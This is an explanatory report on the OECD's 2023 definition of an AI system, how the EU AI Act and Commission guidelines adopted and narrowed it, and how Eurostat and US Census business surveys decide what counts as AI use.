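# The 2023 OECD definition of an AI system and its effect on AI statistics

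## What the OECD changed in 2023 and how the definition works

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries. It compares its members' policies, publishes statistics and writes standards for governments. In May 2019 its governing Council adopted the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also called the OECD AI Principles. The Recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments, and is not legally binding. By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD, including Brazil, Singapore and Ukraine, had also signed up, bringing the total to 46 (OECD, 2024).

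The Recommendation opens with a short list of agreed terms, the first of which is "AI system". The drafters, who started work in 2018, chose not to define AI itself because a system is a more tangible thing for policy to act on, according to *What is AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website. In November 2023 the Council replaced the 2019 definition of this one term. Four months later the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum, which interprets the new wording but is not part of the Recommendation. The definition's stated goal is to set out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the Recommendation.

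That goal makes it a policy definition, which marks out what a principle or a law applies to and leaves room for judgement in hard cases. A statistical definition has to be tighter, so that different people working separately can count the same things in the same way. If one interviewer takes "AI" to include a spam filter and another does not, the percentage of firms using AI depends partly on who asked. *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys* (2021), the OECD's own review of national questionnaires, reported two years after the Recommendation that no official statistical definition of AI existed. It also found the OECD wording rather abstract for the introduction to a questionnaire and somewhat removed from the concrete tools a firm might recognise.

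Statisticians also need definitions to stay the same over time. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2020) write in *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys* that comparability over time is a key requirement of repeated official surveys, and often a reason to leave the survey process unchanged for as long as possible. When an office changes its questions or methods, later figures may no longer be comparable with earlier ones, which statisticians call a break in series. Suppose an office asks firms about five AI technologies and finds that 8% use at least one. The next year it adds a sixth technology to the list and finds 12%. Unless the office also put the old question to some of the firms, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from greater use of AI and how much from the longer list. A new policy definition causes such a break only if somebody rewrites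 a survey question or a list of codes to follow it.

### Why the definition came first

The Council had told its digital policy committee to report on the Recommendation within five years, so a general review was due by May 2024. Expert sessions on the definition began in November 2022. On 16 October 2023 the committee approved a draft of the new definition in a joint session with its working party on AI governance, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The committee approved the memorandum on 15 December, and the OECD published it on 5 March 2024. The rest of the Recommendation was not revised until the ministerial meeting that May.

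In a post written soon after the vote, the OECD gave two reasons for not waiting. The first was technical accuracy, above all about generative AI, which produces text, images or video. The second was strategic, because the European Union and Japan were working on their own AI rules and an early update gave them a common text to align with. The OECD added that this alignment would reinforce its own "foundational position" in international AI governance.

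*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to trace where current definitions come from. Most definitions in standards and regulation go back to the OECD's work, which itself goes back to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook describes an "agent" that perceives its environment and acts on it, which is why the OECD definition refers to objectives and environments. The OECD revised its text in 2023 with the EU's draft AI Act in mind, and the final Act then moved towards the OECD's text.

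### The two texts side by side

Both versions have two sentences. The first defines an AI system, and the second describes how these systems differ from one another.

| Element | 2019 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system that can" | "a machine-based system that" |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
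| Use of input | no mention | "infers, from the input it receives, how to" |
| Outputs | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Environment | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
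| Change after release | no mention | "and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The change to objectives responds most directly to large language models. The 2019 text referred to "human-defined" objectives. The OECD now distinguishes explicit objectives, which a developer programs directly, from implicit ones. For example, a self-driving system may follow traffic rules without any representation of their purpose, which is to protect lives. ChatGPT's developers did not program its objectives explicitly. The model acquired them partly by imitating human writing and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. A reader of the 2019 text could have argued that such a model had no "human-defined" objectives and so fell outside the definition. The new wording removes that argument,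 though the OECD holds that the setting of objectives can always be traced back to a human who began the development, even where the objectives are implicit.

The phrase about inference is entirely new. The OECD says it added the phrase to underscore the role of input, which can be rules as well as data and can come from people or machines. A system infers how to generate an output when it takes input from its environment and passes it through one or more models to compute the output. In the OECD's example of a program that recognises objects in pictures, the input is the pixels of an image, the model is a neural network (a very long algebraic expression with adjustable numbers), and the output is a label for the object.

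The phrase is probably more important than the stated reason suggests, because it is the only part of the 2023 text that could exclude ordinary software. Read literally, the 2019 text covered any machine that makes a decision in pursuit of a goal that people have set, including a vending machine. The 2023 text adds a condition about how the machine gets from input to output.

The OECD presents the addition of "content" as a clarification, although it looks like an extension to generative AI. It holds that content is technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. By that reasoning, the 2019 definition already covered the outputs of text generators, and the new word makes this clear to readers who might not think of an essay as a string of predictions.

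The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match the language of other international processes, and partly because contrasting "real" with "virtual" environments implies that virtual ones are not real. A virtual environment receives real actions from an AI system and sends real input back.

The OECD made two changes to the second sentence. It reworded the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which could suggest that a single system's autonomy goes up and down over time, when the OECD had meant that autonomy differs between systems. It also added adaptiveness, because some systems keep changing after release, such as a recommender that adjusts to one person's taste. An AI system doesn't need to have either property, so a program that never changes after release and only makes suggestions for a person to approve can still qualify.

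### How the memorandum interprets the wording

The memorandum sorts objectives into four kinds, which can overlap within one system. The first kind is explicit and human-defined. A developer writes the goal into the program, often as an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing. Simple classifiers, game-playing programs and planning algorithms have objectives of this kind. The second kind is implicit in rules. The OECD's example is a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop", where the designer's purpose of avoiding accidents is obvious to people but not stated in the program. The third kind is implicit in training data, as with language models, and even the engineers may not know what objectives the data contain. The fourth kind is not fully known in advance, as when a recommender gradually learns a particular user's preferences.

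Much of the memorandum depends on a distinction between building a system and using it. In the build phase, developers turn data, expert knowledge or rules into a model. In the use phase, the system takes new input, such as a search query or a user's prompt, and produces an output. The phases can overlap, since a company may keep training a system after deploying it.

Engineers normally use the word "inference" for the use phase, when a finished model computes an answer. In the OECD's memorandum, "infer how to generate outputs" also covers the build phase, when developers derive a model from inputs or data. A system can therefore qualify through either phase. A credit-scoring formula with fixed weights only multiplies and adds when in use, but if a learning algorithm worked out those weights from past loans, the inference happened during the build phase. A system that people wrote by hand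 can qualify through the reasoning it does when it runs. The OECD's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which were enough to produce legal moves, but its good moves came largely from its capacity to reason about how the game might continue.

The memorandum also ranks predictions as the least autonomous type of output, followed by recommendations and then decisions, which leave the least to people. A driver-assistance system might only predict that a patch of pixels in its camera image is a pedestrian, or it might also recommend braking or apply the brakes itself. All three versions are AI systems under the definition, and each could use the same image-recognition component.

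The OECD describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a task to it. Adaptiveness usually concerns machine learning systems that can keep changing their models after initial development, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice. The OECD explains that this matters to regulators because a safety test done at release may no longer hold once the system has changed, so an assurance of safety would have to cover every future version under every possible stream of data. Testing the system automatically at each adaptation would partly ease the problem.

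The memorandum is weakest in its treatment of the word "model". Sun and colleagues found five different descriptions of an AI model in it, including a component of a system, a representation of something in the world, and any function that maps inputs to outputs. These descriptions conflict. In some of the systems the memorandum describes, the system uses its model and then chooses an action, while in others the model determines the action by itself. The OECD acknowledges in the text that the word has different interpretations. The unclear boundary between model and system makes it hard to decide what counts as one AI system. If fifty products run on one language model, they could be counted as fifty AI systems or as one. Most readers would probably count fifty, but the memorandum does not specify where the model ends and the system begins.

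### A wide scope and no counting rule

The OECD intends the definition to be inclusive. It covers systems from simple to complex, and includes knowledge-based approaches as well as machine learning. Knowledge-based systems, also called symbolic AI, use explicit descriptions of things and their relations, which people often write by hand. The OECD also acknowledges that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum of features. Public opinion about what counts as AI also changes. For example, people once widely regarded optical character recognition, which turns images of printed text into editable text, as AI, but most no longer do, although it still uses textbook AI methods.

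In its memorandum, the OECD advises users of this broad definition to exercise judgement when deciding on the relevant scope, and adds that a specific context may call for further criteria to narrow or tailor the definition. A regulator worried about bias might concentrate on machine learning, while one worried about welfare claimants might concentrate on systems that help decide who receives public benefits. This is sensible advice for a legislator, who can choose criteria to fit the harm in question and leave disputed cases to regulators and courts.

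Statisticians cannot leave borderline cases to judgement, as the OECD does. Three programs for checking invoices illustrate the problem. The first rejects anything above €10,000. The second combines thirty rules written by an experienced auditor to decide which invoices look suspicious. The third learned from past cases of fraud. The third is an AI system by any reading, and the second very likely is, as a knowledge-based system. The first also receives input, serves an objective and produces a decision, but whether comparing a number with a limit counts as "inferring" is a matter of judgement. Two careful statisticians could apply the same definition and classify it differently. Because programs of the first kind are so common, this disagreement could outweigh whatever the survey was supposed to measure. Extra criteria would solve the problem within one office, but if each country chose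 its own, their figures would still not match.

Statisticians who have reviewed the OECD definition have tended to write their own. An expert group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, reviewed it when considering how household surveys should ask about AI. The ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) recommends a different definition, adapted from Statistics Austria, which refers to technologies that imitate reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. This definition is meant for the people who design questionnaires and train interviewers, not for respondents. The questions themselves should name concrete activities, such as using a chatbot to find information. The group also restricted measurement to conscious use, because people often do not know that a service they rely on contains AI. None of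 these restrictions follows from the OECD text, but they make AI use something an interviewer can count.

National accounts, the framework behind figures such as GDP, have taken a similar approach. The UN Statistics Division's *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the National Accounts* reports that most of the 48 respondents to a consultation, drawn from 46 economies, supported defining AI as a computer program that runs a system whose recognition and reasoning are consistent with a human's. This definition is hardly more precise than the OECD's, and some respondents wanted it changed. Strassner, in *AI data and the update of the System of National Accounts*, describes a proposal to show AI as an "of which" item under computer software. That would narrow the task of measuring AI, because countries would be splitting a total they already measure, though they would still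 have to decide which software counts as AI.

The OECD's own economists face the same gap. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) describe the OECD definition as the only one with close to universal acceptance. They add that countries, and organisations within them, may still classify AI activities differently, and that no robust statistical framework for AI investment exists. They therefore estimate investment by taking economy-wide totals for things like research, software and specialists' pay, and multiplying each by a share of AI activity derived from patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics. Their baseline figure for the EU in 2023 is €257 billion, within a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. An earlier estimate by AI Watch, a European Commission project, put EU investment in 2020 at between €12.7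 billion and €16 billion. The 2023 baseline is at least 16 times the earlier estimate because the two studies include different kinds of spending and identify the AI part of it differently, not because investment grew that much in three years. A shared definition of an AI system did not help reconcile them.

### What has happened to the text since 2024

The OECD's 2026 copy of the Recommendation still contains the AI system definition of November 2023. When ministers revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, they addressed misinformation, misuse and the ability to override or shut down a harmful system, among other things. The OECD's report had proposed changes to only two of the agreed terms, "AI system lifecycle" and "AI knowledge".

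The OECD also hasn't reinterpreted the definition in any way that changes its scope, though it has applied it to newer technology. In February 2026 it published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which maps the features of AI agents onto the elements of the existing definition. According to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post about the paper, an AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex task and pursue it over a long period with little supervision. The OECD evidently saw no need for a new definition to cover either. But agentic AI makes the question of units harder, since each agent in a group could meet the definition and so could the group as a whole.

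Sun and colleagues consider open wording appropriate in a non-binding standard, where nobody's obligations depend on the exact boundary. They see a problem when lawmakers copy the text into a binding law and have to use it to assign duties.

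## How the EU AI Act adopted and narrowed the definition

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, made the OECD's definition a legal threshold, so the Act's rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition. The Act prohibits a few uses of AI systems, sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones and requires transparency for some others. Most AI systems fall outside these groups and face no requirements. The definition therefore matters most in areas such as credit and public benefits, where the Act treats many uses as high-risk.

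### From a list of techniques to Article 3(1)

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 with a definition that relied on a list of techniques in an annex. The list included general statistical procedures and optimisation methods as well as machine learning (Poretschkin, *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, 2026). A list like this suits counting because two people can check a program against it and usually agree. Critics objected that the definition would have covered many conventional programs. Some also feared that a fixed list would miss future techniques, or that lawmakers could not update it fast enough.

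The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, removed the annex in a compromise draft and moved the techniques into two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before a law's articles. That draft named logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, as a machine learning technique. The final Act does not mention logistic regression, and its definition in Article 3(1) names no techniques.

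According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI" for legal certainty and international convergence. The recital does not name the OECD, but Article 3(1) repeats most of the OECD's 2023 wording. Unlike the OECD text, the recital also states that the definition should not cover systems that automatically carry out "rules defined solely by natural persons" (human beings). A recital helps courts interpret an article but is not itself a rule, so the EU did most of its narrowing outside the definition.

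### Article 3(1) beside the OECD text

The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. Four days later, the Commission published an approved draft of guidelines on how to interpret it. *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (European Commission, 2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and open to updating. The Commission formally adopted them on 29 July 2025 as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), document C(2025) 5053 final. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list of systems inside or outside it is possible.

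The guidelines divide Article 3(1) into seven elements:

| Element | OECD text of 2023 | Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | Same | Covers hardware and software, including quantum computers |
| Autonomy | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | A necessary condition |
| Adaptiveness | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional |
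| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same | Goals internal to the system, as distinct from the purpose its provider intends |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same | The indispensable condition that separates AI from other software |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same | Four broad categories |
| Environment | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same | The system actively affects its surroundings |

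The Act keeps the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had reworded to avoid a misreading, but recital 12 removes most of the ambiguity by explaining it as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". More importantly, the Act makes autonomy part of the test for what counts as an AI system, whereas the OECD mentions it in a second sentence about how AI systems differ.

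The autonomy condition excludes very little. The European Commission rules out only systems designed to work solely under full manual control. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it produces the output by itself. Poretschkin points out that ordinary software would also meet the condition if autonomy only means running without human intervention. The phrase about adaptiveness excludes even less, because "may" makes adaptiveness optional, as it already was in the OECD definition.

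Whether software counts as an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on whether it infers. The Commission at first follows the OECD closely on inference. It cites the OECD memorandum when distinguishing a building phase from a use phase, and accepts that a system can infer "how to generate outputs" while developers are building it. It then excludes several kinds of software that seem to meet that description.

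### Software that the Commission places outside

The least controversial exclusion is basic data processing, in which software follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The European Commission's examples are a database query for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet and a program that calculates a population average from a survey. The Commission also excludes software meant only to describe data, test hypotheses or draw charts. A sales dashboard is outside the definition if it shows regional trends without recommending what to promote.

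Simple prediction systems also fall outside the definition, even if they technically use machine learning. The Commission's test is whether a "basic statistical learning rule" could achieve the same performance. Its examples include using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast and predicting a shop's daily sales from their mean.

The Commission's guidelines exclude classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good approximate solutions. This conflicts with the OECD's memorandum. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches possible moves with the minimax algorithm, which assumes that each player picks their best reply, and scores positions with a hand-written formula. Deep Blue worked in broadly this way, and the OECD counts it as an AI system. The exclusion is also inconsistent with the guidelines' own list of techniques that count as AI, which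 includes "search and optimisation methods".

The last group consists of some systems for mathematical optimisation. The definition excludes, for example, a machine learning model that approximates cloud physics to speed up a weather simulation, and one that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate bandwidth. The Commission argues that these models improve computational performance and do not adjust their decision-making "in an intelligent way". Use over many years is one sign that a system belongs in this group.

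### Three systems on the boundary

Suppose a shop forecasts its weekly sales with a linear regression: sales = a + b × price + c × temperature. The analyst chooses this equation, and a computer finds the values of a, b and c that best fit past sales. Under the OECD memorandum this is an AI system, because the analyst derived the model from data in the build phase.

Under the guidelines, whether the shop's forecast counts as AI depends on one badly written sentence. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *What is an AI system?*, takes this to mean that linear regression is not AI. A narrower reading excludes only tools that make optimisation faster, and the forecast does not do that. Even then, it might be excluded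 as a simple prediction system, depending on how much better it performs than an average. A firm whose only possible AI is such a forecast could truthfully report using AI in a survey that follows the OECD memorandum and report not using it in one that follows the guidelines.

Hand-written expert systems are easier to classify under the OECD definition, which includes knowledge-based systems. For example, doctors might encode several hundred rules linking symptoms to diseases, which a program combines to suggest a diagnosis. The European Commission's guidelines classify early medical expert systems of this kind as AI because they draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. But people alone defined the rules, and recital 12 excludes software on that basis. The guidelines also refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to recognise them.

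Before the guidelines appeared, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, tried to resolve this tension by stressing the word "how". In their example, a program that decides asylum cases by applying rules people wrote is outside the Act, regardless of its complexity or the stakes, because it infers the decision and not how to decide. A program that first worked out its own method of deciding, and then applied it, would be covered. They doubt that purely logic-based programs of this second type exist, and the logicians they informally consulted gave them no reason to think otherwise, but they allow that expert systems with an extensive knowledge base might be an exception. The Commission's later example supports including expert systems, at least where the program reasons from its rules to a conclusion that nobody wrote down in advance.

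A neural network that classifies photographs, such as the OECD's object recogniser, is an AI system under both documents. The Commission lists image classifiers trained on labelled pictures among its examples. But this agreement depends on the network's size. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and turns z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A single artificial neuron can do the same calculation. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), published on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, uses a similar comparison with linear regression to argue that the basic computing operations cannot separate AI from traditional software. If one neuron is outside the definition and a large network is inside, the guidelines do not specify where the boundary lies.

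### How much the data must decide

Poretschkin's framework classifies such cases more systematically, by grading the extent to which data, rather than people, shape how a system turns inputs into outputs.

| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people specify the whole calculation | Hard-coded rules, averages |
| 1 | The numbers in an equation whose form people chose | Linear and logistic regression |
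| 2 | Which of several predefined structures the system uses | Regression with automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | The structure itself | Decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods |
| 4 | The features that represent the input, as well as the structure | Deep neural networks, large language models |

Level 0 is outside the Act, and Levels 3 and 4 have the capability to infer. The status of Levels 1 and 2 is unclear because paragraph 42 can be read in two ways. If it excludes regression models, Level 1 may be outside the Act and Level 2 is an intermediate case. On the other reading, fitting an equation to data counts as deriving a model from it, so inference begins at Level 1. The framework applies only to systems that learn, so it cannot be used to determine whether the Act covers expert systems.

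Poretschkin tested the levels on two credit scorecards built from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Lenders use scorecards to turn facts such as income and late payments into points. For the first, a decision-tree algorithm divided variables such as income into bands, and another automated procedure selected the variables. For the second, people chose the bands and variables after looking at summary statistics. Logistic regression then set the weights in both. Poretschkin assigns each system the level of its most data-driven step, so the semi-automated scorecard is at Level 3 and the manual one is at Level 1.

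The two scorecards performed almost identically, scoring 0.8517 and 0.8502 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One payment that was 30 to 59 days late lowered a borrower's score by 13 points on the first scorecard and 14 on the second. If Level 1 is outside the Act, a lender could avoid the Act's requirements with nearly the same scorecard by having staff choose the bands. Anyone counting AI systems would also have to ask how the lender built its scorecard, because they cannot tell from the finished formula.

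### The dispute over regression

The exclusions respond to a reasonable complaint about the 2021 annex, that it would bring ordinary software under AI law. Recital 12 also calls for distinguishing AI from "simpler traditional software systems". Companies were using regression long before anyone proposed to regulate AI, and a short regression equation is relatively easy to inspect. During the Commission's consultation, industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression should count as AI. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported on the day of publication that the Commission had excluded it on request.

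Opponents reply that simple methods can still do serious harm. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression remains within the Act when it helps decide, for example, who is eligible for public benefits. CADE reports in *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* that the digital rights group CDT Europe took a similar position on credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare when the Commission consulted on separate draft guidelines for high-risk systems. The OECD says a simple system may still carry risk, although its safety may be easier to assure. That is a reason to apply lighter checks to a regression model, but not to exclude it from the definition of AI.

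The Commission's reasoning also contradicts Recital 12, which describes the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing. Paragraph 42 describes models that have this capacity but do not go beyond basic data processing. Both the ICCL and Poretschkin object to this. Poretschkin adds that developers use optimisation to fit regression models, which generally has nothing to do with making optimisation faster. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, calls the test of long use "hardly a principled basis" for defining AI.

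The critics have the better case on the wording of the Act, because recital 12 includes deriving models from data in its account of inference, and fitting a regression derives a model from data. The drafting history supports them less because legislators dropped an earlier reference to logistic regression. That could mean they wanted to exclude it or just that they no longer wanted to list methods.

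### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which made the first formal amendments to the Act, left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). In the Act's list of definitions, it only narrowed the meaning of "safety component" and added entries for two sizes of company. The narrower meaning affects which AI systems count as high-risk, but not which software counts as AI. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

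The Omnibus also provides for a list of codes that sort AI systems by product law, biometric use and underlying technology. Authorities will use the codes to specify which high-risk systems an assessment body is competent to check, although the list resembles the start of a statistical classification. A code can apply only after somebody has decided that the software is an AI system.

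## How business surveys decide what counts as AI

In a business survey, the person who fills in the form decides whether the firm's software is AI. The statistical office can influence that decision only through what it puts on the form. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, writes a model questionnaire on firms' use of information and communication technologies (ICT) every year, and national offices base their own versions on it. For the 2025 survey, they sampled 157,000 of the about 1.53 million firms with at least ten workers (Eurostat, 2025).

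The AI questions begin with a short paragraph explaining what the term refers to, followed by examples such as face recognition systems and warehouse robots. The respondent then answers yes or no to each technology on a list. A firm that answers yes at least once is counted as an AI user. Eurostat weights the results by number of firms and publishes the percentage that use AI. A carmaker with hundreds of AI systems therefore adds no more to the figure than a ten-person law office with one program for transcribing dictation.

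The list of technologies in a survey matters more than the definition above it. A firm whose software fits the definition but matches none of the listed technologies has no way to report that it uses AI. Many respondents also skip introductory text, according to the OECD's 2021 review, *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys*.

### Nine definitions and a test in Sweden

The review compared nine definitions: the OECD's own, Eurostat's and those of seven countries. Denmark's statistical office described software that "thinks", while Israel's referred to "making machines intelligent". These phrases are so vague that most respondents would probably read them similarly. The definitions differed more in their examples and exclusions. South Korea named Siri and Alexa as examples of AI, whereas Canada and Sweden told firms to leave out personal virtual assistants. A firm whose only AI was an Alexa speaker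 would therefore have counted as an AI user in South Korea but not in Canada.

Statistics Sweden tested its definition on 15 firms and five public bodies in cognitive tests, in which interviewers go through draft questions with respondents to find out how they understand them. Technology firms already had a grasp of AI. People who did not work directly with ICT or digital services tended to focus more on the examples than on the definition. Statistics Sweden had included examples because respondents who knew little about AI could not tell when it was part of a larger system, but the tests showed a risk that respondents would treat the examples as a list of requirements. The office then added more examples, including security systems and diagnostics.

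Twenty organisations are too few to estimate how common this is. But if many respondents behave this way, a statistical office could change many more answers by adding one familiar product to its examples than by rewriting its definition to match the OECD's 2023 text.

The OECD's reviewers found no official statistical definition of AI in 2021, and the national accounts have since come closest to providing one. Coyle and Poquiz's *Making AI Count* reports that the updated international standard, the 2025 System of National Accounts, introduces AI as a distinct asset. While the standard was being prepared, a paper for the UN Statistics Division suggested restricting AI to software, on the grounds that a self-driving car is a car that includes an AI system. Eurostat, by contrast, lists self-driving vehicles themselves among its AI technologies. The accounting approach helps a country decide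 which spending to record as investment in AI, but it does little to help a survey respondent decide whether a chatbot or a forecasting tool counts as AI. For surveys of firms, Eurostat's model questionnaire is the closest Europe has to a statistical definition.

### What Eurostat changed in 2025

In 2020, Eurostat scattered its AI questions among those on subjects such as robotics and big data because it found the proposed definitions too complicated. It first gave AI its own set of questions in 2021. The wording has changed since then, and the main changes can be dated from national versions of the questionnaire. Statistics Norway's *Community Survey on ICT Usage and E-Commerce in Enterprises 2024* (2024) still has the 2021 definition. Luxembourg's 2025 version, STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), has the new one. Ireland's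 Central Statistics Office kept the new definition in its *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026).

| Part of the form | 2021 and 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does with data | "gather and/or use data" | "gather, use and/or produce data" |
| Purpose | To predict, recommend or decide "the best action to achieve specific goals" | "for example to make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" |
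| Generative AI among the examples | No | Yes |
| Machine translation among the examples | Yes | No |
| Item on generating language | Written or spoken language | Also programming code |
| Item on generating pictures, video or audio | None | Added |
| Technologies listed | Seven | Eight |

There were smaller edits before 2025. By 2024, for instance, the item on image recognition also mentioned videos.

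The 2025 wording resembles the OECD's revision, which had added "content" to the outputs of an AI system, but it may not be a response to it. Neither the Luxembourg nor the Irish form mentions the OECD or gives a reason for the change. Eurostat also dropped the reference to goals, while the OECD kept "objectives". The spread of generative AI would have been reason enough to update the form. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a set of slides from a conference on technology statistics, describes the difficulty of capturing new developments while still measuring use over time.

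The share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.65% in 2021 to 8.06% in 2023, 13.48% in 2024 and about 20% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The change of wording cannot explain the rise up to 2024, because firms answered almost the same questions in 2024 as in 2021. It could explain part of the rise of about 6.5 points between 2024 and 2025.

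The effect of the new item may well be small. A firm that used ChatGPT to draft letters could already answer yes in 2024, under language generation. The new item, on pictures, video and audio, adds a firm to the count of AI users only if the firm uses none of the other seven technologies. National offices could estimate this effect from their records by counting the firms that said yes to that item alone. They could not estimate the effect of the form's new introduction this way, because some firms may have used a text generator in 2024 without thinking of it as AI, then recognised it as AI in 2025 because the introduction mentioned "generative AI".

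Eurostat's notes on the survey, updated in December 2025, warn about such changes in general but do not single out AI. They explain that improved questions need new codes, which break the time series, and that changes in definitions restrict comparisons over time. For the AI figures up to 2024, the footnotes to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, a repost of a Eurostat news item, record a break in 2023 for France and Sweden. The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, describes AI use as more than doubling in the two years after 2023, which treats the figures before and after the new wording as one series.

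### The American question

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which produces new figures every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services. The Bureau's *BTOS Core Questionnaire V4* gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI. In autumn 2023, 3.8% of businesses said yes, according to the Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023).

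On 17 November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. It kept the same examples of AI, so the change affected which uses counted but not which technologies. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that measured use nearly doubled, to 18%. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and publishes a rival index of AI adoption, had argued for months that the official figure was too low.

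According to the Bureau's account, quoted by Ramp, some respondents in the interviews that led to the change had thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others first answered no but turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. These are different problems. A consultancy that uses AI in its work for clients and answers no has misunderstood the old question, but a factory that uses AI only to screen job applicants is correct to answer no.

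The jump to 18% therefore combines newly included uses with corrected misunderstandings. It may also include some real growth, since a government shutdown had interrupted the Bureau's reports before the change. Ramp is right that the old figure understated total business use of AI. Its claim that the official rate was not moving is less convincing, because the rate more than doubled, from 3.8% to about 9%. Poleg, who charts the survey on a personal website, notes that use was already rising before the change, and plots the two wordings separately so that readers don't mistake the jump for pure growth.

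A Census economist told Ramp that they had opposed the new wording because it meant starting again, so the survey could no longer track adoption from 2023 onwards. Census could have kept the old and new results comparable by asking some firms the old question for a few more months.

The new series has been much steadier. The national figure stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. A supplement to the survey now covers 15 business functions, including human resources and marketing. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) present evidence from it in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. If the Bureau continues to collect this detail, researchers will be able to separate AI in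 production from AI in the back office, but not for the years before the change.

### One firm on three forms

A hypothetical furniture maker with 40 employees has only two pieces of software that anybody would call AI. One is a chatbot that answers job applicants' questions in ordinary language. The other is a regression that forecasts next month's sales from past sales and prices.

| | US question before November 2025 | US question since | Eurostat's list |
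|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring chatbot | No, because hiring is not production | Yes, as a virtual agent | Yes, under language generation |
| Sales regression | Probably no, for the same reason | Depends on whether the respondent calls it machine learning | Depends on the same judgement |
| The firm as a whole | Non-user | User | User |

The firm starts to count as an AI user in the American figures without installing anything. A recruitment agency using the same chatbot could have answered yes to the old question too, because the chatbot would be part of the service it sells.

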